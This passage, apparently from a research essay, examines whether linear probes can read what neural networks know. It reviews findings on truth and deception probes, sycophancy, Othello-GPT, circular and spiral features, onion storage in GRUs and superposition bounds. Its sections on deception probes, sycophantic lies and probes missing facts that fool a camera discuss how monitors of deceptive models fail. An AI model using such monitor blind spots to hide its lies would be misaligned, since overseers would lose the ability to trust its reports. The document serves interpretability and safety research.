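| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model answered yes every time, so its answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Its scores usually ranked valid conclusions higher, but all of them were above the threshold for answering yes. Raising that threshold increased its accuracy to 81.0% without any access to the inner layers. Only the remaining difference between the last two columns reflects information that requires a probe to read, and that difference nearly disappears in the larger models.

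A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change a ranking. The comparison does weaken the general claim that models know much more than they show. It also shows that a truth probe can mix several signals. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, so it could often classify a conclusion by its plausibility alone. On conclusions that swapped two roles but kept the same words, the probe without premises reached only 0.592, while a probe on the full problem reached 0.915. In those cases the model must have compared the conclusion with the premises.

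A probe may also read something true that isn't specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. The models compared were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe can do well by detecting that a question is hard. On questions that only one of two models got right, probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in every comparison, which is fair evidence that these probes read something about the particular model's memory, but it accounts for a small part of their accuracy.

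### New topics, negations and kinds of lie

If a probe reads whether the model takes a statement to be true, it should keep working when the topic or wording changes. Negation is a hard test because the truth of a negated statement depends on an exclusive-or of whether the original fact is true and whether the statement is negated. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from the fourth layer on. In layers 4 to 10, they got negated facts almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

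A natural explanation is that the early probes read whether a city and a country belong together, and the model takes several more layers to combine this with the word "not". If so, the probes failed as soundness would lead one to expect, because they couldn't supply an exclusive-or that the model hadn't yet computed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly proposes that generalisation across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe.

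In other failures, the probe seems to have learned the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes that Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 with a classifier that sees only the words. The classifier was trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. It got every answer wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers tend to come first in true statements. The published probe on a model with 13 billion parameters did hardly better, with 7% of its answers right. The one on a model with 70 billion parameters got 55% right, which is close to guessing but far above the classifier's score, so it must have picked up something besides the wording.

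Probes also transfer poorly between whole tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear probes trained on one task generally fail on others in three models of moderate size. The exceptions were tasks where probes limited to a few activations used many of the same ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that negation and a change of source material caused failures, but a change between formal and informal language had little effect.

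Deception probes, which detect whether a model is lying, can appear much more general than they are. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But each subject had only twelve facts, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template the lies shared. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes much of these probes' fragility to narrow training data. In tests on the Gemma 3 models, probes trained on text in varied styles reached average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. Training on varied styles also removed an apparent tendency for probes to work worse on larger models.

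The most relevant case for the vault is sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken view. A probe that mistook the user's belief for the truth would miss these lies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five types of truth. Probes trained on any one type worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. The model's later training as a chatbot seems partly responsible, since probes transferred substantially better between sycophancy and the other types in versions of the model without that training.

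A linear probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them, including sycophancy. So there is a direction that tracks the truth across these cases, and the narrower probes lacked the labelled examples needed to rule out the alternatives. Researchers can create such examples when they know that the user is wrong. But the vault's owner would need labelled cases in which a robber had fooled the people doing the labelling.

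## Which facts does a network use that a linear probe cannot read?

The probes for truth mostly failed because their training data had fixed them on the wrong direction, and more varied labels could repair that. Sometimes no labels help. The network uses a fact, and yet every linear probe for it does badly. This can happen in three different situations, which people often run together:

- **The wrong question.** The network stores a closely related fact along a direction, and a linear probe can read that one as soon as someone asks for it.
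- **Several directions.** No single weighted sum captures the fact, but a few weighted sums together do, so it is still linearly decodable.
- **Nonlinear storage.** The fact isn't linearly decodable at all, and the network needs nonlinear steps of its own to recover it.

Only nonlinear storage is a plain counterexample to completeness, the claim that some linear probe can read whatever the network has worked out.

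### Seven weekdays on a circle

Suppose a network stores the day of the week in two numbers,

x = cos(2πk/7) and y = sin(2πk/7)

where k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The days are then seven evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. Neither number identifies the day by itself, since x is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. With both numbers, a linear probe with one row of weights per day can name the day every time. The weights for each day point towards its place on the circle, so the right day gets a score of 1 and no other day gets more than 0.62. The day of the week needs two directions, but a linear probe can read it.

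Yes-or-no questions about the day are harder, because a single weighted sum can only divide the circle with a straight line. A line can cut off Wednesday, or Saturday and Sunday together because they are neighbours. But no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because the segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the segment from Tuesday to Thursday, and two crossing segments can't lie on opposite sides of a line. The best line gets five of the seven days right. Only unbroken runs of days are separable, and they make up 44 of the 128 possible sets of days (counting the empty set and the whole week), which matches Cover's formula.

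If the two numbers were the network's only record of the day, it would need a nonlinear step to compute whether today is Monday, Wednesday or Friday. A linear probe's failure on this question wouldn't show that the network computes the answer, because most networks have no use for that set of days and so contain nothing for the probe to read. A real layer also has thousands of activations, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate any subset of seven points in general position, so small departures from the circle might make the set readable. To show that a network stores a fact nonlinearly, researchers therefore have to show both that linear probes fail on all the activations and that the network uses the fact.

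### Black and white in Othello

For about a year, a small model of the board game Othello seemed to meet both conditions. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-tile board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model saw each game only as a list of tiles in the order of play, with no board and no rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a version without any games that began with one of the opening moves, which excluded a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it can't simply have memorised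 its training games.

They then trained probes to classify every tile as black, white or empty. On the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4% of the tiles, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained copy of the model. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%. These nonlinear probes had an error rate of about 25% on the untrained copy, so they couldn't have been reconstructing the board from the list of moves by themselves.

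To test whether the model used the board state, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations step by step until the nonlinear probe classified one chosen disc as the opposite colour. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. They concluded that the model had an essentially nonlinear representation of the board and used it to choose moves.

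Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned the last of these conclusions by changing the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These were the accuracies on each probe's best layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
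|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The linear probe with the new labels did better than the nonlinear probe with the old ones. Nanda and colleagues could also use its directions to edit the board much more simply. To flip a disc, they added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the step-by-step method. They could also remove a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 when they changed nothing.

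The new labels are natural for Othello. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which describes a similar probe, points out that a player needs to know only which discs are their own and which are the opponent's to work out the legal moves, because the rules are the same for both colours. Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that collected information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others that did so only from the opponent's, which suggests that the model builds its board in these terms from the start. Othello is therefore not a counterexample to completeness, because a linear probe can read the board when it is trained with the right labels.

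### Had the nonlinear probe been inferring?

The old and new labels differ by a single logical step. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move, and t be 1 if that player is Black. The disc is black when m and t are equal, which is exclusive-or with its outputs reversed. A linear probe can't compute this from separate records of m and t, but a nonlinear probe can, using one hidden neuron per tile to detect when both are 1.

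The linear probe's score of 75% fits this explanation. Averaged over a game, about half the tiles are empty, so a probe that identifies every empty tile and guesses the colour of every disc is right about three-quarters of the time. (A threshold could get more of the colours right, but the usual training loss penalises confident mistakes, so for an exclusive-or it pushes the probe towards giving equal probability to both colours.) Othello-GPT also doesn't seem to make this exclusive-or readable as a by-product, unlike LLaMA-2-13B, which did so with "Alice" and "not".

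So the nonlinear probe was very probably inferring the disc's colour from two facts it read from the model: whose disc was on the tile and whose turn it was. The successful interventions couldn't reveal this because they never changed whose turn it was. While the turn stays the same, changing a black disc to white is the same as changing "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. Such an intervention can show that the network uses the information the probe relies on, but not that the network represents it in the probe's terms.

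Still, the probe inferred very little compared with what the model computed. The hard part of the problem is tracking every disc through dozens of captures, and the probe's failure on the untrained model shows that the probe couldn't do this itself. In the terms of Christiano and colleagues, the nonlinear probe was close to a direct translator, since it took what the model had computed about each disc and expressed it in the words people use for the game. A rule that allowed only linear probes would have excluded it, although its answers were nearly all correct and came from the model. The Center's report had already described this drawback, using the example of a translator that tests two variables for equality.

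Othello's rules are public, so a researcher could guess which labels would suit the model. The owner of the vault would have to guess the concepts of a predictor that may model the world quite differently from a person. Nanda and colleagues give an example from physics in which it is debatable which concept is the right one. If a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, one of its neurons might hold the square of the distance between them. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may suit the network better, because the formula for gravity uses squared distance. A linear probe for distance would be inaccurate under either description.

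### Does every feature have a direction?

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents *all* the features it uses as linear directions, while the weak form is that it represents *some* of them this way. Lee and colleagues credit the distinction to Lewis Smith, who made it in 2024.

Completeness needs something close to the strong form, because the weak form allows any number of facts that no linear probe can read, including the one about the diamond. Lee and colleagues also object that nobody can refute the weak form, since a defender can dismiss every counterexample as a feature that wasn't one of the "some". They propose narrower claims instead, each about one feature in one layer of one model. Each claim has two parts. The first, formation, is that some linear map recovers the feature with an average error below a tolerance set in advance. The second,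 use, is that editing the representation changes the model's output in the way that the edited feature implies. In Othello-GPT, "mine or yours" passes both tests, while "black or white" fails the first.

Their survey lists many features that appear to be linear in at least one model, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leaning. It also lists counterexamples to the strong form, which it calls circles, spirals and onions after their shapes. These counterexamples have very different consequences for a linear probe.

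### Circles and spirals

Language models store weekdays roughly on a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that can't be broken down into single directions. A point's position on a circle is such a feature because its two coordinates depend on each other. When one is at its maximum, the other must be zero, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence. The latitude and longitude of a place, by contrast, vary more or less independently, so each can count as a separate feature. An automated search of GPT-2 found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century.

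Engels and colleagues tested whether models use such circles by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations at the name of the day to that day's point on a circle. They then moved the point to a different day and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all the problems. In the early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as copying over the entire layer from a problem about the other day, so two numbers carried nearly everything about the day that the models needed for the sum.

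The models use the circle, and a linear map can read it. Engels and colleagues explain in a footnote that they call the feature nonlinear only because it has more than one dimension. It is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space. Lee and colleagues list the circle as a counterexample to the strong form, which is fair if every feature must have a single direction. But their own test of formation allows a target with several coordinates, and the weekday circle is linear by that test. Like the made-up example, it needs several directions, which doesn't count against completeness.

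A circle doesn't prove that a model computes with it. GPT-2 has the weekday circle too, but solved only 8 of the 49 problems.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as a generalised helix, a spiral that climbs as it turns. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, while others go round circles. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, 7, 17 and 27 share the same point but lie at different heights on the spiral. Weighted sums can recover both the height and the position on the circle, though this again takes several directions. A linear probe for odd and even numbers would fail on that circle alone, because odd and even numbers alternate around it, but it would succeed if the spiral also included a component that repeats every two numbers.

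Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add numbers with what they call the Clock algorithm, which works with the angles on these circles. Adding two angles requires products, as a standard identity shows:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

A linear probe therefore can't get the last digit of a sum from separate spirals for the two numbers. It can't even tell whether the sum is odd, because that is the exclusive-or of whether each number is odd, which a linear probe can't compute. Once the model has added the numbers and represents the sum as a spiral, a linear probe can read the last digit. Users of linear probes would like all nonlinear structure to work this way, with a fact becoming readable only once the model has computed it.

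The models could in principle add using only the coordinate that grows steadily with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they use the circles for accuracy, much as people add digit by digit instead of with a slide rule. In preliminary tests on one of the models, GPT-J, the steadily growing coordinate was so noisy that adding with it alone would have been considerably less accurate. A researcher who assumed that the model represents a number's size along one direction, and fitted a single weighted sum to read it, might therefore get a less precise value than the model has.

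Researchers can also read too much into a curve, for example by treating the weekday circle as continuous, with the points between Monday and Tuesday standing for times of day. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this reading in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" shifted the representation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B with explicit clock times. They found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

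They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activations along the circle towards the next day. The hour the model predicted hardly changed. When they pushed equally hard in a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, the prediction moved by one to two hours. The model stores and uses the time of day, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane. A linear probe on the full activations could find it there, whereas the angles on the circle contain only a faint trace that has almost no effect on the model's prediction.

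Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. When they moved an early layer's activations around the ring at a steady speed, later layers changed little near each weekday and a lot between weekdays. This result counts against a probe that treats every point on a fitted curve as a meaningful value, but not against a linear probe that names the day.

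The survey by Lee and colleagues also describes features in some vision and language models that seem to depend on how close the activations are to a central point. A linear probe can partly read these features. Its weighted sum can show which of two such points is closer to the activations, because the squared activation terms cancel when one squared distance is subtracted from the other. It can't show whether the activations lie within a given distance of one point, because that region is a ball and a flat boundary can't enclose it.

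### Tokens stored by size

The clearest example of nonlinear storage comes from gated recurrent units (GRUs), a much simpler kind of network. A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single list of numbers, called the state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Even the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in the state, repeated at least 95% of new sequences without a mistake.

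A linear solution would give every token at every position its own direction, with one for "b in second place" and another for "b in third place". This takes 270 directions, which is a lot to fit into 64 numbers. The larger networks, with 512 or 1,024 numbers, store each position separately. The smallest ones use one direction per token, whatever its position, and mark the position by the size of the vector along that direction.

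Csordás and colleagues built a toy version in which each token is 0.4 times as strong as the one before. The sequence a, b, c becomes

state = 1 × **a** + 0.4 × **b** + 0.16 × **c**

where the letters in bold are the directions of the tokens. The strongest token is a, so the network outputs a and subtracts it. What remains is 0.4 × **b** + 0.16 × **c**, where b is now the strongest, and so on. Because each factor is less than one half, all the later tokens together are weaker than the current one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since the network has to peel off one layer to get at the next.

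Suppose a linear probe has to decide whether the second token is b. If the token directions are perpendicular, the best it can do is to measure the state's strength along **b**, which is the sum of the sizes for every position where b occurs:

| Is b first? | Is b second? | Strength along b |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 to 0.27 |
| No | Yes | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| Yes | No | 1.00 to 1.27 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.40 to 1.67 |

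As the strength increases, the right answer changes from no to yes, back to no, and then to yes again, so no single threshold on the strength can separate the yes cases from the no cases. Similarly, no single threshold on a number's size can separate numbers with an odd second digit from those with an even one.

The trained networks behaved as this picture predicts. Csordás and colleagues compared a linear probe, a standard nonlinear probe and one that they had designed to peel the onion. Each had to recover the whole sequence from the state at the end of the input. The middle column is for networks of the same size that didn't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, which they would need in order to peel:

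| Probe | 64 numbers | 64 numbers, no feedback | 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% | 99% |
| Standard nonlinear | 4% | 95% | 100% |
| Onion | 97% | 96% | 100% |

The middle column shows that linear probes don't fail on every small network. Without feedback, the network can't peel, and it learns a mostly linear representation.

The small networks must use the stored tokens, because the state is their only link between reading the sequence and repeating it. Csordás and colleagues edited the state to replace one token with another. In networks whose state has 64 numbers, an edit scaled to the token's position gave the correct new sequence 87% of the time, while edits confined to linear subspaces succeeded at most 1% of the time. The failure of the linear edits shows that the small networks use the onion. The success of the position-scaled edit alone wouldn't have shown this,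 because that edit also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, whose storage is linear. As in Othello, an edit can work even when it is based on a description that doesn't match how the network represents the information.

The strong form of the hypothesis and completeness are therefore both false, at least for these networks. Allowing nonlinear probes would hardly have helped, because the standard one recovered only 4% of the sequences. Recovering the rest required a probe that imitated the network's own procedure, and its designers could build it only because they had studied how the network's gates close during a sequence.

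It is much less clear whether onions matter for large language models. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion suits only data that a network reads back in a fixed order, and that they didn't look for onions in transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. They argue that large models face a similar pressure to compress, since they have far more features than activations. But a model can also compress features by storing them in overlapping directions, and the GRUs used linear storage when they had room.

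### Who runs the company?

Evidence about facts in an actual language model comes from *relations*, such as the one that links a country to its capital or a company to its chief executive. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues asked whether one linear map per relation could stand in for the model's own computation. The map takes the activations for the subject, such as the name of a country, and turns them into an estimate of the model's final activations:

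final activations ≈ W × subject activations + b

The same W and b must work for every subject of the relation. The model's last layer converts the map's estimate into a word, and the map counts as faithful if the model itself would give the same word.

For most relations, the linear maps reproduced the model's answers reasonably often. For chief executives, no linear method tested reproduced them more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies when asked. Hernandez and colleagues infer that the model decodes this relation in a more complicated, nonlinear way.

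This looks like nonlinear storage, and the model's correct answers show that it uses the information. But the evidence is weaker than for the onions, because the activations for a company's name may not encode who runs it in any form. They may only identify the company, and the model may look up the chief executive in later layers, after processing the question. If so, the linear map failed because the model hadn't worked out the answer yet, and a sound probe should fail in that case. Deciding between these explanations would require finding where the person's name first affects the computation.

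In either case, the answer becomes linearly decodable before the model gives it. The model's last layer is linear, so when the model names the right person, a linear map has read the first part of that name from the final activations. The onion networks also have a linear output layer, and each token becomes linearly readable when the network has to output it. If a linear probe fails at one point in a network, researchers should therefore try later layers and positions before concluding that a linear probe cannot read the fact.

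It would also help to know in advance which facts a network is likely to represent linearly. According to Lee and colleagues, the best evidence so far comes from Merullo and others, who found in 2025 that a relation tends to be linear when its subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. Countries and capitals appear together far more often than companies and chief executives. Nobody has shown that frequency is the cause, and Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why some features are linear and others aren't. If the pattern extends to other kinds of facts, linear probes will miss more of the rare ones, and thefts that fool the camera are presumably rare.

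The vault's owner can't rely on the last layer to make the fact readable either, because the predictor outputs video rather than answers about the diamond. The predictor may need the diamond's real position only for some intermediate step, and nothing in its training requires that step to encode the answer along a direction that a linear probe could read.

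## If a feature is stored along a direction, can a linear probe always read it?

The smallest recurrent networks defeated linear probes because they used one direction for the same token at several positions. It would be natural to conclude that a linear probe works whenever each feature has a direction of its own. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that this is false. They separate two claims that people often treat as one:

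- **Linear representation.** The activations f are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature: f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ. In matrix form this is f = Az, where the columns of A are the directions.
- **Linear accessibility.** For each feature i there is a set of probe weights bᵢ such that the weighted sum bᵢ · f is close to zᵢ.

Elhage and colleagues argued that a neuron in the next layer can select any feature that has a direction. This holds when a layer has enough dimensions for its features, but it can fail when many features share a few dimensions.

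### How other features leak into the score

Substituting the sum for f shows what a probe for feature i returns:

bᵢ · f = z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ · aₘ)

One of these terms is the signal, zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ), which equals zᵢ if the probe's weights make bᵢ · aᵢ = 1. The rest are *interference*, where every other active feature j raises or lowers the score by its strength zⱼ times bᵢ · aⱼ.

Linear probes can read features without interference even when the features' directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two activations represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text about a happy cat produces their sum, (2, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) reads "cat" as 1, and one with weights (0, 1) reads "happy" as 1. Both readings are exact because each probe's weights are perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

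This stops working in superposition, when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. At least one feature's direction must then be a combination of the others. If a₃ is a combination of a₁ and a₂, for example, a probe that ignores a₁ and a₂ also ignores a₃, so any probe that responds to the third feature must also respond to at least one of the first two. Superposition can still be useful to a network if features are sparse, meaning only a few are active in any one input, because inactive features cause no interference.

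The smallest case has one activation and two features, each either 0 or 1, on opposite directions of the same axis. The activation is z₁ − z₂. A linear probe for the first feature can return this number as it is, and a rectifier (the ReLU again) replaces it with zero if it is negative:

| Active features | First feature's true value | Linear probe | Rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
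| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When only the second feature is active, the linear probe returns −1 and the rectifier correctly returns 0. No decoder can get both the first and last rows right, because the activation is 0 in both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well each method does when the features occur independently. The best linear estimate, over all choices of weight and constant, accounts for only half the variation in the first feature, however rare the two features are. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the rectifier accounts for 99%.

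The example counts less against linear probes when they are used for yes-or-no questions, though, as most are. A linear probe that treats outputs above ½ as yes is right in the same three rows as the rectifier.

Five features in two dimensions are enough to make a linear probe with a threshold fail too. Suppose their directions, a₁ to a₅, point in order to the corners of a regular pentagon, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found in trained toy models, and at most two features are active at once, each at strength 1. The 16 possible combinations produce 16 different points, so a nonlinear decoder could always identify which features are active. But when features 1 and 3 are active, their activations add up to about 0.618 × a₂. A linear probe for feature 1 would have to output yes at that point, but no at zero, where no features are active, and no at a₂, where only feature 2 is active.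 The yes point lies on the line between the two no points, so no linear boundary can separate it from both. By symmetry, no linear probe can read any of the five features in every case, even though each has its own direction.

### How many dimensions does linear reading need?

Suppose a layer stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover their strengths from about k log(m/k) dimensions. This is a classical result of *compressed sensing*, the theory of how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. The decoder picks the list of feature strengths whose absolute values have the smallest sum, out of all the lists that would produce the observed activations. For suitable feature directions, including most random ones, that list is the true one. The decoder must solve this problem again for each input, whereas a linear probe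 applies the same weights every time.

Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs about k² dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of active features. If m is the total number of features, k² log m dimensions are enough and (k²/log k) × log(m/k) are necessary, apart from constants that depend on the permitted error. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and quadruples those needed for linear decoding. The total number of features matters much less because only its logarithm enters the bounds. If k stays fixed, the number of features that linear probes can read grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

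*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. The results are about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 20,000 for linear decoding, and a typical layer of 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. These figures illustrate the growth rates but shouldn't be treated as estimates for a real model, because they assume every unknown constant is 1. Garg and colleagues were also mainly interested in values of k, the number of features active at once, on the order of log m, which is about 14 here rather than 100.

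The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. In d dimensions, each entry of a direction is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a coin toss, and each feature's probe uses the feature's own direction as its weights. The signal is then exactly zᵢ. The overlap between two different directions is typically about 1/√d. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features can't shift a score by more than ε. Because overlaps shrink as 1/√d, making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The factor log m comes from requiring the limit to hold for every pair of features, since the chance that a given pair exceeds it falls exponentially with d.

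Garg and colleagues also prove that about k² dimensions are necessary. Their proof has to cover every possible choice of directions and probes, including probes that differ from the feature's own direction, as the one for "cat" did. They consider a table with a row for each probe and a column for each feature, whose entries are the products bᵢ · aⱼ. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1. The table's rank, the number of independent rows, can't exceed d, because each entry is a product of two vectors with d numbers. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere has a high rank. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair in which one feature shifts the other's probe by more than ε/k.

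We can draw a line between the two features of every such pair. Turán's theorem, a standard result about graphs, implies that if every large group of features contains a linked pair, there must be so many lines that at least 2k features each shift the same probe by more than ε/k. At least k of these shift it in the same direction, so when those k are active together, the error is greater than ε.

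Adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe hardly helps. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds when every feature is either on or off and a probe's score only has to exceed some threshold exactly when its feature is on. A bias moves the threshold. An activation function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, can't reverse the order of two scores, so it can't separate cases that a threshold on the original score leaves mixed. To do better, a decoder has to combine several weighted sums nonlinearly, for instance by estimating which other features are active and subtracting their contributions. Garg and colleagues don't establish how much a two-layer decoder would gain.

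### Every combination, or most of them?

These bounds apply to a layer in which linear probes can read every feature in every combination of k active features. Researchers usually judge a probe by its average accuracy, a much easier standard to meet because positive and negative interference tend to cancel. With random directions, the interference from k features is typically about √(k/d), but in the worst case it grows in proportion to k.

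Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores a million features along random directions, and a random 100 of them are active at strength 1. A linear probe along one feature's direction then gives scores that average 0 when the feature is inactive and 1 when it is active, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 in both cases. With a threshold of 0.75, the probe detects about 95% of the feature's appearances and gives a false alarm on about one input in a million. But if the 100 active features are the other features whose directions overlap most with the probe's, the score is about 6 even though the probe's own feature is inactive.

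Older work on compressed sensing supports this distinction. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2008) analyses a decoder that computes one weighted sum per feature, along the feature's own direction, and selects the k features that best match the activations. With random directions, the number of dimensions it needs is proportional to k log(m − k), with no k² term. *An Estimation Theoretic Approach for Sparsity Pattern Recovery in the Noisy Setting* (2009) notes that this is the same growth rate as for the Lasso, a standard nonlinear method, when the noise level and the spread of feature strengths are fixed.

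The factor k² therefore comes from requiring a guarantee that covers every combination of features. Most purposes don't need that guarantee, but the vault does, because a new kind of robbery might activate features that rarely occur together. Good average accuracy on the labelled cases is little evidence of how much interference an unfamiliar combination would cause.

### Would training pack features this tightly?

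Completeness can therefore fail even if the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is true. A network could store a fact along a direction and recover it with its own nonlinear layers, even though no linear probe could read it.

Training might avoid this, because a neuron in the next layer reads features much as a linear probe does, so if a probe couldn't read a feature, the network would need further layers to decode it. But this applies only to features that the next layer reads individually. As Garg and colleagues note, a layer amounts to one linear probe per neuron, so a layer of a few thousand neurons can't read a million features one by one. A network may also use a feature without recovering its value accurately.

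When features are correlated, weight decay also favors keeping only the main patterns in which they vary together, according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). If a network instead relies on ReLUs to filter out interference, each feature's direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. Keeping only the main patterns reduces that sum to the number of dimensions, which is smaller, and lets a linear decoder recover whatever follows those patterns.

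How easily a probe can read a feature should also depend on how important the feature is. In a toy model that Shi and colleagues review, the best solution gives each of the most important features its own dimension, drops the least important ones, and makes the rest share. A bound on all features at once doesn't imply that any particular one is hard to read, so a fact that the network depends on heavily may well have a direction with little interference from other features.

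### What trained networks do

Prieto and colleagues measured the two kinds of storage in a small network trained on real text. The network had to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage into 800 activations, then reconstruct the list through a ReLU. The researchers counted a word as readable if a decoder explained at least half the variation in whether the word was present. By this standard, a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder.

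The standard used here is strict for linear probes, so the result is weaker evidence against completeness than it seems. In the example with two opposite features, a linear estimate also accounts for no more than half the variation, but a threshold answers the yes-or-no question almost perfectly when both features are rare. A threshold may also be able to read some of the 4,073 words. The network also isn't a language model, and it never has to compute anything from the words it stores.

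The same experiments show that interference can help. In a version with 1,000 activations, a linear decoder recovered the months of the year with an R² of 0.98, even though their directions overlapped. "December" raises the score for "Christmas", which is usually correct because the two words tend to occur together. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction. This makes a linear probe more accurate but less sound, because part of its score for "Beatles" is inferred from the other words in the passage.

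Barin-Pacela and colleagues used simulated data to test linear probes on combinations of active features that were missing from the training data. They trained a probe to detect whether the first feature's strength was above ½. With up to 500 features, it was about 83% accurate on the missing combinations. Sparse coding, which estimates the feature directions from unlabelled data and then works out the active features separately for each input, reached 92%. When given the true directions, it reached about 97%, even with 10,000 features, so the information was there. But when it had to estimate the directions of thousands of features, it did so badly and was less accurate than the linear probe.

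Interference may not fully explain why the linear probe fails. In the main illustration, the first feature always occurs with the second during training, so a probe can learn to rely on the second. This would make the probe less accurate on new combinations of features even if no directions overlapped.

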